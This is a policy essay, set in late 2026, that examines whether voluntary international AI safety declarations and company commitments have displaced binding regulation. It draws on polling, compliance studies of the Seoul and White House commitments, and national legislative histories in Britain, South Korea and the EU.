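Surveys from the past year show broad support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

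People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. Brazilians, however, slightly preferred rules written by companies. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

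The participants also rated each proposal separately, and even those from technology companies scored above the midpoint of the scale on average. So people want AI regulation, but many would apparently accept it from the companies themselves. This should discourage critics who hope the public will see through a weak alternative.

American voters' support for binding rules looked firmer in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. When they had to choose, 65% wanted government review of the most capable models to be required and 22% wanted it to be voluntary. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%. Overall, 62% preferred safety standards led by government, while 24% preferred standards led by companies. The institute wrote the questions, but the polling company YouGov got similar answers when it repeated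 a set of the institute's questions in 2023.

Neither survey refutes the claim that declarations reduce support for binding rules, because neither showed a declaration to only some respondents. The poll would have found that 65% of voters wanted required review whether declarations had lowered support from 75% or raised it from 55%. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment varied the features of the proposals but not what people knew about existing agreements.

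Choosing an option in a survey also takes little effort. A declaration could make people less willing to campaign for a law without changing the opinion they state in a survey.

The poll shows that support for a strict measure depends heavily on the alternatives. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% once voters could instead choose data centres with compulsory safeguards. In both cases the milder alternative was also binding, so the results are consistent with a moderate law displacing a stricter one, but they don't show that a voluntary declaration could do the same.

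A pollster could repeat the institute's question now and compare the answers with those from June. But news of AI agents breaking into real companies' systems came out between June and the autumn declarations. That news could easily have raised demand for rules enough to hide any fall caused by the declarations, so a direct test needs random assignment.

### A direct test

The simplest version would assign adults at random to read one of four short texts:

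- Control: recent facts about the dangers of advanced AI, with no mention of a declaration.
- Plain: the same facts, plus a news report of a declaration and what its signatories promised.
- Voluntary: the plain text, plus a sentence explaining that signatories have no legal duty to keep their promises.
- Partial: the plain text, plus a sentence naming the major governments and AI developers that did not sign.

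Everyone would then answer the AI Policy Institute's question about required and voluntary review. If support for required review were lower in the plain group than in the control group, that would show that reading about a declaration can reduce demand for binding rules. Higher support in the plain group would favour the defenders.

The other two texts would help explain any fall in demand for rules. If the fall disappeared once people learned that the declaration was voluntary, they had probably relaxed because they overestimated it, as the lulling argument assumes. If the fall remained, they were content with a promise they knew was unenforceable, which is closer to pre-emption. A smaller fall in the partial group would suggest that the finding about companies that stay out also applies to AI.

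Researchers could learn more by asking participants about two bills, one that copies the declaration and one that goes further. That would test the explanation for why Dana and Nadler got different results from Malhotra and colleagues. Researchers could also offer participants the chance to email their representative, which takes some effort, and ask the main question again a month later.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the declaration lowers support for required review from 65% to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96. The number of people needed in each group is:

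(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)²

= 7.84 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0025

≈ 1,466

That is about 1,470 people per group, or 5,880 for all four. If the AI Policy Institute had split its sample of 1,007 into two groups, it could have reliably detected only a fall of about 9 points or more.

Comparing the declaration texts with each other would require many more people. If the sentence about voluntary status halved the fall, researchers would need about 5,950 people per group to distinguish 60% from 62.5%. A survey the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's would have enough people for two groups only if researchers combined all seven countries.

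Even a clear experimental result would have to be scaled down to account for voters who never hear of the declaration. If a declaration lowers support for binding rules by five points among people who read about it, but only one voter in ten hears of it, national support falls by half a point. But legislators and their staff are more likely to know about the declarations, and a small change in their views could decide whether a bill passes. A similar experiment on legislators would therefore be at least as valuable as the one on voters.

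It would also be harder to run. In 2015, only about 6% of the state officials whom Malhotra and colleagues invited completed the survey. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so the same response rate would produce just over 400 replies. The researchers could manage with fewer people by asking each legislator for an opinion before and after reading the text, so that each serves as their own comparison. They should also try especially hard to recruit members of the committees that handle AI bills, because those members' opinions may matter most.

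## What the texts promise and how far the promises were kept

If a declaration replaces a rule, how much is lost depends on what the signatories promised and whether they did it. Four texts cover most of the range. Governments alone adopted the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and General Assembly resolution 78/265 of March 2024, the UN's first AI resolution. Companies alone made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which are separate from the statements that leaders and ministers agreed there. Governments and companies together signed the Paris Call of November 2026.

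| Text | Main verbs | Who should do what | By when | Could outsiders recognise a breach? | Who would judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | Governments cooperate on understanding the risks and act "as appropriate"; developers are open about their plans | Meet again in 2024; no other date | Only if governments had not met again | Nobody |
| Resolution 78/265 | "resolves", "encourages", "calls upon" | Governments develop AI rules, help poorer countries and stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | No date | Rarely | Nobody |
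| Seoul commitments | "undertake", "will", "commit" | Companies publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds and hold back models they cannot keep below them | Framework by the Paris summit of February 2025; no other date | Yes, for a missing framework; hardly, for a crossed threshold | Nobody; each company sets its own thresholds |
| Paris Call | "commit", "agree", "recognize" | Developers disclose known risks, support outside evaluation and build shutdown mechanisms; governments protect whistleblowers | No date | For a few promises, such as a public repository of test results | National authorities, for standards they set or recognise; otherwise nobody |

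### The wording of the four texts

The governments at Bletchley made almost no promises specific enough to check. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, they resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, but each government decides for itself what is appropriate. They only encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only clause with a date expressed a hope of "meeting again in 2024", and the Seoul summit took place six months later. Governments also kept a vaguer promise to support international research on frontier AI safety. Experts from many countries now write a regular scientific assessment that began at Bletchley, and its latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

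Some of the Bletchley Declaration's wording reappears in later texts. The companies at Seoul adopted its definition of frontier AI almost word for word. The Paris Call lists much the same dangers as the declaration, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This supports the defenders' claim that summits create a shared language for describing risk, although here the language passed only between voluntary texts.

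The General Assembly's resolution, reproduced in AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), covers many more subjects. It applies only to non-military AI and deals mostly with development, such as closing the digital divide and building skills in poorer countries. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, the American representative who introduced the text spoke of the many existential challenges that AI poses. The resolution mentions discrimination, inequality, accidents and malicious actors, but not loss of control. Its strongest request is that governments and others "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The Assembly did not name any such systems or appoint anyone to identify them, so a government accused of using one can simply disagree.

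In the resolution, the Assembly encouraged governments to adopt domestic regulation, which counts against the critics on one point. A government that cited the resolution as a reason not to legislate would be misreading it. But the Assembly encouraged governments to regulate in line with their own "national priorities and circumstances", so a government that does nothing has not clearly ignored the resolution either.

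The Seoul commitments are much more exact. In the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds
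- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot
- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris.

The promise to hold back dangerous models is the most far-reaching in any of the four texts, and the UK government featured it prominently in its announcement. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", so a company can set them high enough that it never crosses them.

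The companies may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. This change is hard to call a breach because OpenAI announced it, even though it could weaken what the company promised.

The Paris Call has no dates. In the text that Government.nl published, developers commit to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already allows some outside testing could keep this promise without changing anything. The commitment to build mechanisms to shut models down is more demanding, since it covers training and internal use, but usually only people inside a company could tell whether such a mechanism exists and works.

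Other promises in the Paris Call will be easier to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments committed to offer AI company employees confidential channels for reporting serious risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository and the channels exist, but the Call sets no deadline, so nobody can say that they are late. The Call also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model, which is partly what CeSIA meant when it complained of missing limits.

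Three more governments soon joined the six that the Prime Minister of Canada first listed as signatories, but the United States and China were still absent. The Paris lists also omit Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which had all made the Seoul commitments. Of the nine companies on the later Dutch list, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had made those commitments. The newer text therefore added to the promises of only some of the leading developers that had made commitments at Seoul.

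### Which companies published a safety framework

The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined the original 16 companies (MLex, 2025). The most useful later count comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025.

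| When the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Between the summit and the deadline | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Joined in February 2025 and had published by December | Magic, Nvidia |
| Nothing by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai |

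*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not kept the promise.

Some of the eight have a partial excuse. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that builds none has little to put in a framework. Inflection was hardly a frontier developer when it signed, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. But the companies made no exception for such cases when they promised to publish a framework. Mistral and Zhipu are harder to excuse, because both kept releasing models that competed with those of larger developers. Mistral has since signed the Paris Call.

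Not all 12 published frameworks count as successes for the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Google DeepMind had published its framework only four days before the companies made the commitments.

The timing of the other companies' frameworks is better evidence that the promise mattered. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, and xAI published a draft, in the first ten days of February 2025, though they could have done so at any time in the previous eight months. Some might have published eventually anyway, but it is hard to explain why six companies did so in the same ten days without the deadline. A voluntary promise with a date therefore seems to have changed what several large companies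 did, or at least when they did it.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a document is only part of what the companies promised. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten had published at least a draft, but the group found that only six had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among those that had published something but not met every part. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies received an F.

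The grades depend on one campaigning group's judgement, but a more detailed study reached a similar conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. A bigger problem was that the frameworks were often worded too vaguely for readers to predict what a company would do, judge whether its plans were adequate or tell whether it had kept its word.

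The eight companies without a framework broke a clear promise, and a fine might well have made them keep it. The other 12 published frameworks, but a law that only required publication would not have made theirs more precise. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the missing frameworks are a problem of obligation and the vague ones are a problem of precision. Legislators who now require safety frameworks by law can fix the first problem and still leave the second.

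The Midas Project and the framework researchers were not against voluntary commitments. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's director, called the Seoul promises "an extraordinary step forward" in the same press release that announced the failing grades. Henry Papadatos, who worked on the framework study at the French non-profit SaferAI, is on the Canadian list of Paris Call signatories. Both evidently thought a weak promise could be useful if someone checked it.

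### Testing before release

Companies made a looser promise about testing. At Bletchley, leaders from ten countries, the EU and several AI companies backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on the importance of governments and developers working together. Four large developers also agreed there to open their models to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The article cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

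Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The exchange illustrates the critics' argument well, because the government answered a question about an unkept promise by pointing to a new one. But a press office's answer is not evidence that ministers were about to legislate and changed their minds because of Seoul.

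### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments is against Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called the release experimental. It did not publish a model card, which usually reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Critics said that first card lacked detail.

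In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was honouring them and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It also said that it had given the model to the UK's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, only after the release.

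The two sides mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about what Google had promised. On three points, the wording allows both readings.

- **Testing:** Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model. Google said it had done so, and outsiders could not check this on the day of the release.
- **Reporting:** Companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline. A critic can reasonably say that a safety report is of little use once millions of people have the model. Google can reasonably say that it published one.
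- **Outside involvement:** Companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company could keep this promise by explaining that none do.

The commitments do not define deployment, so it is unclear whether a model counts as deployed when Google makes it available to the public but calls it "experimental." If it doesn't, a company could postpone several of its duties by keeping the label.

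Google probably kept to the letter of the commitments but fell short of their purpose, which was to let outsiders see how a company had handled the risks. No court or summit secretariat could rule on whether it had complied, so both sides could keep saying they were right. A binding rule with the same wording would have been just as ambiguous at first, but a regulator or judge would eventually have decided what it meant, and other companies would then have known what to do.

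### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises, though it concerns a national text rather than an international one. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven companies, on subjects such as security, testing and public reporting. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The paper scores all 16.

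1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One was whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats.
2. They searched for what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports.
3. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 decisions, and gave a source and a quotation for each.
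4. Where the two disagreed, which happened in about a quarter of cases, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a score.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run the model without permission. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, it can't be higher than 21%.

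A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company scored zero whenever Wang and colleagues found no public proof, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and a few of the 11 develop hardly any models of their own. Actual security is therefore probably better than 17% suggests, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

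Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but those that make no image or sound models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for any reasonable step towards a goal, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

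Companies did well on promises that suited them commercially. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology.

The scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of a high score reflects what the company would have done anyway.

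The companies said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Defenders can point out that this makes the voluntary promises a stopgap. But nothing in the arrangement brings a law any closer, and without one the stopgap could last indefinitely. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is doing a great deal when it has changed nothing, which is close to what critics mean by lulling.

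### If a promise took the place of a law

All of this evidence helps show how much the public would lose if a declaration replaced a binding rule, but it is almost no help in determining whether one did. Eight companies could have ignored the Seoul deadline whether governments had dropped a law they were about to pass because of Seoul or had never planned one, and the list of missing frameworks would be the same in either case.

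The two questions can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose that with neither a declaration nor a law, five of the 20 companies would have published a framework by the end of 2025, and that with a law 19 would have. Both numbers are invented. With the Seoul commitments, 12 did. If Seoul displaced no law, it added seven frameworks. If it displaced a law that would otherwise have been in force, it cost seven. Writing *p* for the probability that it displaced one, the expected change is:

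7 × (1 − *p*) − 7 × *p* = 7 − 14*p*

On these numbers, the Seoul commitments did more good than harm unless the chance that they displaced a law was above 50%. Better compliance would have made the gain larger and the possible loss smaller. Compliance matters to the dispute because the worse it is, the less risk of displacement a sensible government should accept. If only eight companies had published, the gain would have been three and the possible loss 11, and a 22% chance of displacement would have been enough to make the commitments a mistake.

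The calculation treats all frameworks as equally useful, though some are more useful than others. It also assumes that companies would have obeyed a law almost perfectly. Companies break laws too, and regulators are often slow to act, so a fair comparison is with the compliance a law would have achieved in practice.

### Making failure visible

Defenders respond to the poor results by arguing, with good reason, that the companies' promises made it possible to list those without a framework. Most of the industry had published no safety framework before May 2024, but a developer that had promised one and still had none after February 2025 had missed a deadline it had accepted in public.

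Outsiders have used these promises to judge the companies' conduct. The Midas Project built its tracker around the Seoul deadline, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the tracker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both the White House study and SaferAI's study of the frameworks. The 60 parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a promise, not just of carelessness.

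But visibility has done little to improve compliance so far. Ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework or a draft by the deadline. After ten months of public criticism, METR's December 2025 list included the same ten and none of the other six. The clearest improvement was at xAI, which replaced its draft with a final version in August after missing its own May target. Embarrassment probably works best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety, and those companies were the least likely to miss the deadline.

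Broken promises are also easier to spot when the promises are precise. Anyone can see that a framework is missing, but it takes specialists with 65 criteria to show that a published one is vague, and even they can't see whether a company's security measures work. A company that publishes a vague framework therefore gets most of the credit for keeping its promise, with little risk of being caught breaking one. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project had this in mind when he warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep.

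Wang and colleagues suggest an easy improvement. Six months after making a commitment, each company would publish a report on what it had done to meet each part, including whether it had changed anything because of the promise. For the Paris Call, the reports would be due in May 2027. The companies would be assessing themselves, so someone else would need to check the reports. But outsiders would have a deadline to hold the signatories to, which the Call itself lacks.

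## What national lawmakers did after Bletchley and Seoul

If declarations change what lawmakers do, some of the effect should appear in official documents. Critics would expect to find officials citing a declaration, or a voluntary promise made at a summit, as a reason not to legislate, while defenders would expect laws and official codes that borrow a declaration's terms. Examples of both exist, though neither is common.

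| | Main binding rules on powerful AI models | Work began | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | First bills in 2020 | January 2026 |
| European Union | AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | Draft in April 2023 | August 2023 |
| California | SB 53 | Bill in January 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Bill in March 2025 | January 2027 |
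| United States, federal | No comprehensive statute | | |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier AI | Promise in June 2024 | |

Work on the Korean, European and Chinese rules began before governments met at Bletchley in November 2023, so the declaration they issued there can't be the reason those rules exist. It could still have changed later drafts of the Korean and European laws.

### Britain's promised law

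Britain fits the critics' argument better than any other country. It hosted the Bletchley summit, and the Labour Party won power after promising a law on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

British politicians preferred international summits to new AI laws long before Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea of a global AI summit in London to a 2018 House of Lords committee that thought existing regulation was enough. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply five general principles. Britain would probably have had no frontier AI law at the end of 2023 even if the Bletchley summit had never happened.

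Three months after the Bletchley summit, UK ministers made voluntary promises part of their formal test for legislating. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), they wrote that they would consider a law only "if we were not sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively" and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Companies therefore made a law less likely by keeping their promises. The voluntary measures included safety policies that seven companies had published before the summit at the technology secretary's request, and the companies' pledge to give the new AI Safety Institute priority access to their models.

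Defenders can quote the same document, in which ministers also wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". They outlined a possible law that would place duties on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models, with thresholds based on computing power and capability tests. They also warned that commercial incentives might conflict with the public good. The government would have had little reason to publish this if it wanted voluntary promises to end the discussion of binding rules.

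There is also slight evidence that work on the summit and the institute may have diverted effort from legislation. Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, told a parliamentary committee that "so much of our effort" since the 2023 proposals had gone into building the institute and running the Bletchley summit, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But he was explaining why the government had begun to put more emphasis on safety, and he did not say that the same officials would otherwise have drafted a law.

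Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech two weeks after the election, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was more tentative, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Jones (2026) recalled in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. According to Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government had intended to announce an AI bill in the speech but pulled it at the last minute without giving a reason.

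Ministers then described a bill that would turn the summit's voluntary arrangements into law. The government told the UK Parliament that it would give the AI Safety Institute a statutory footing and a permanent remit. Tech Monitor reported that in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the voluntary testing agreements were working but leading developers needed a legally binding version. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* traces those agreements to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. These steps fit the stepping-stone argument, but the bill did not appear when expected.

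In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she did not expect a broad AI bill in the session starting in mid-2026 (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one. Andy Burnham later replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Four days after Breese's article, Narayan promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

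### The reasons ministers gave

Successive ministers gave different reasons for waiting. In 2024 the Conservatives wanted to understand the risks first. Kendall preferred specific laws, such as ones to protect children online. Narayan argued in autumn 2026 that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued, which is different from a ban.

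Britain's reasons for delaying an AI law have kept changing, so no single one is likely to be the full explanation. Many observers suspect the real reason is American pressure. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to align with the Trump administration, TechRepublic reported. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls this the "Washington effect" and thinks it is most visible in Britain. If these observers are right, Britain would have had no law even without Bletchley.

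Still, ministers have repeatedly answered questions about legislation by pointing to the institute that came out of the summit. In July 2025 Viscount Colville told the House of Lords that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without the safety card it had promised, and asked whether this strengthened the case for compulsory testing. He attributed the promise to Bletchley, though it resembles the one companies made at Seoul. Lord Vallance replied for the government that safety was very important and that it had formed the institute for this reason (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a debate that December, an MP asked for an AI bill and disputed the government's view that companies were "conforming with international agreements" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Narayan said in the same debate that the institute had tested over 30 frontier models.

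On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a law could lead Britain to lose access to frontier models and that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive. This reasoning supports the critics more directly. Officials also feared that a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American tools, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

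The officials' fear is the strongest British evidence that a voluntary promise can hinder a law. Developers promised access at Bletchley, the government built an institute that depends on it, and the risk of losing that access has become an argument against regulation. This can happen even if nobody is lulled into believing that the arrangement is enough, because companies could withdraw access that the government values.

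The better a voluntary scheme works, the more ministers risk by replacing it with a law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that voluntary access is worth 60 to the public, and that a testing law would be worth 100 if developers stayed in Britain and nothing if they left. Ministers should then legislate only if the chance that developers would stay is above 60%. If there were no voluntary scheme, the law would be worth trying at any chance above zero.

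Reynolds's own worry was broader and did not depend on Bletchley. He feared that if developers stopped selling their latest models in Britain, businesses and the public would lose them too. He may be overestimating this danger, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell models in the EU under the AI Act, though Britain is a much smaller market. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

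In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, rejected the case for relying on goodwill. It praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

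On 30 November Burnham proposed another international text, a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with guardrails on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His government also promised to pass a binding cyber security bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill covers organisations that AI might attack and does not regulate how developers build AI. The journalist Shehab Khan objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

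Six days after Burnham's announcement, Reynolds said that no single country could pass a frontier AI law on its own. He was not quoted as saying that the Compact made a British law unnecessary, so this is not yet a case of a minister citing a declaration as a reason not to legislate. But if ministers insist on international agreement first, and the agreement on offer is voluntary, a British law could be delayed indefinitely.

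Campaigners also cite Bletchley when criticising the government. Joseph Miller of PauseAI said he expected the country that hosted the summit to lead efforts towards an international agreement, "not duck it". A declaration can give supporters of binding rules a standard to hold ministers to, though ministers have so far been able to ignore it.

### South Korea

South Korea also hosted a summit, but it passed an AI law seven months later. Members of its National Assembly had been proposing AI bills since 2020, and a committee had approved a combined version in February 2023. All pending bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit. The new Assembly started again and passed the AI Basic Act in December.

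The Act requires companies to label AI-generated content and sets extra requirements for AI that could seriously affect people's lives, such as systems used in medical care or hiring. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

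The summit's clearest effect on the law is the provision for a Korean AI safety institute. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced plans for the institute at the Seoul meeting. It opened in November 2024, and the Act gave it a statutory basis a month later. Britain promised to give its own institute a statutory basis but has not done so.

Whether the summit helped the law pass is less clear. The Assembly had been working on AI legislation for years, but hosting the summit may have made it embarrassing to drop the subject when the old bills lapsed. Researchers could learn more by comparing the February 2023 draft with the final Act. If only the final Act contains the duties on the largest models, it is more plausible that the summit influenced it, although those duties could also have come from the EU or the United States.

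### The European Union

The best documented attempt to use a voluntary text against a binding rule took place in the EU, as did the clearest case of a law copying a declaration.

By November 2023 the European Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Later that month France, Germany and Italy, which had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct. They suggested the codes could follow principles from the Hiroshima process, under which the G7 had published a voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October.

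This comes very close to what critics mean by avoidance. While a binding rule was under negotiation, three governments proposed an alternative based on a voluntary international text. They also had industries to protect, notably the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. But in December negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. Having a voluntary text as an excuse was not enough to defeat a law that already had strong support.

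The final Act also repeats a 14-word phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. Its introductory recitals describe the dangers of the most capable models and attribute to "international approaches" a concern with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital creates no duty, but it helps courts and regulators interpret the articles that do, including the one that requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

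Defenders of the declarations are right that a summit's language can reach binding law within months. But the European Parliament had voted for duties on these models before the Bletchley summit, so the summit's wording explains a duty that was already planned. There is no sign that Bletchley sped up the AI Act.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model.

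In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul promises on safety frameworks and risk thresholds. Unlike those promises, it requires companies to send their framework to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. They must also always consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the duties underlying the Code.

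The Code could resemble the Seoul commitments because both came from earlier texts, rather than because the experts copied Seoul. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and the British government recommended the practice to other developers before Bletchley under the name "responsible capability scaling". Seoul's contribution was probably to get more companies to adopt frameworks, so a regulator who required one was asking for something much of the industry already had.

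Meta published a safety framework by the Seoul deadline but refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying it went further than the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Adopting a practice voluntarily evidently didn't commit the company to accepting a regulator's version of it.

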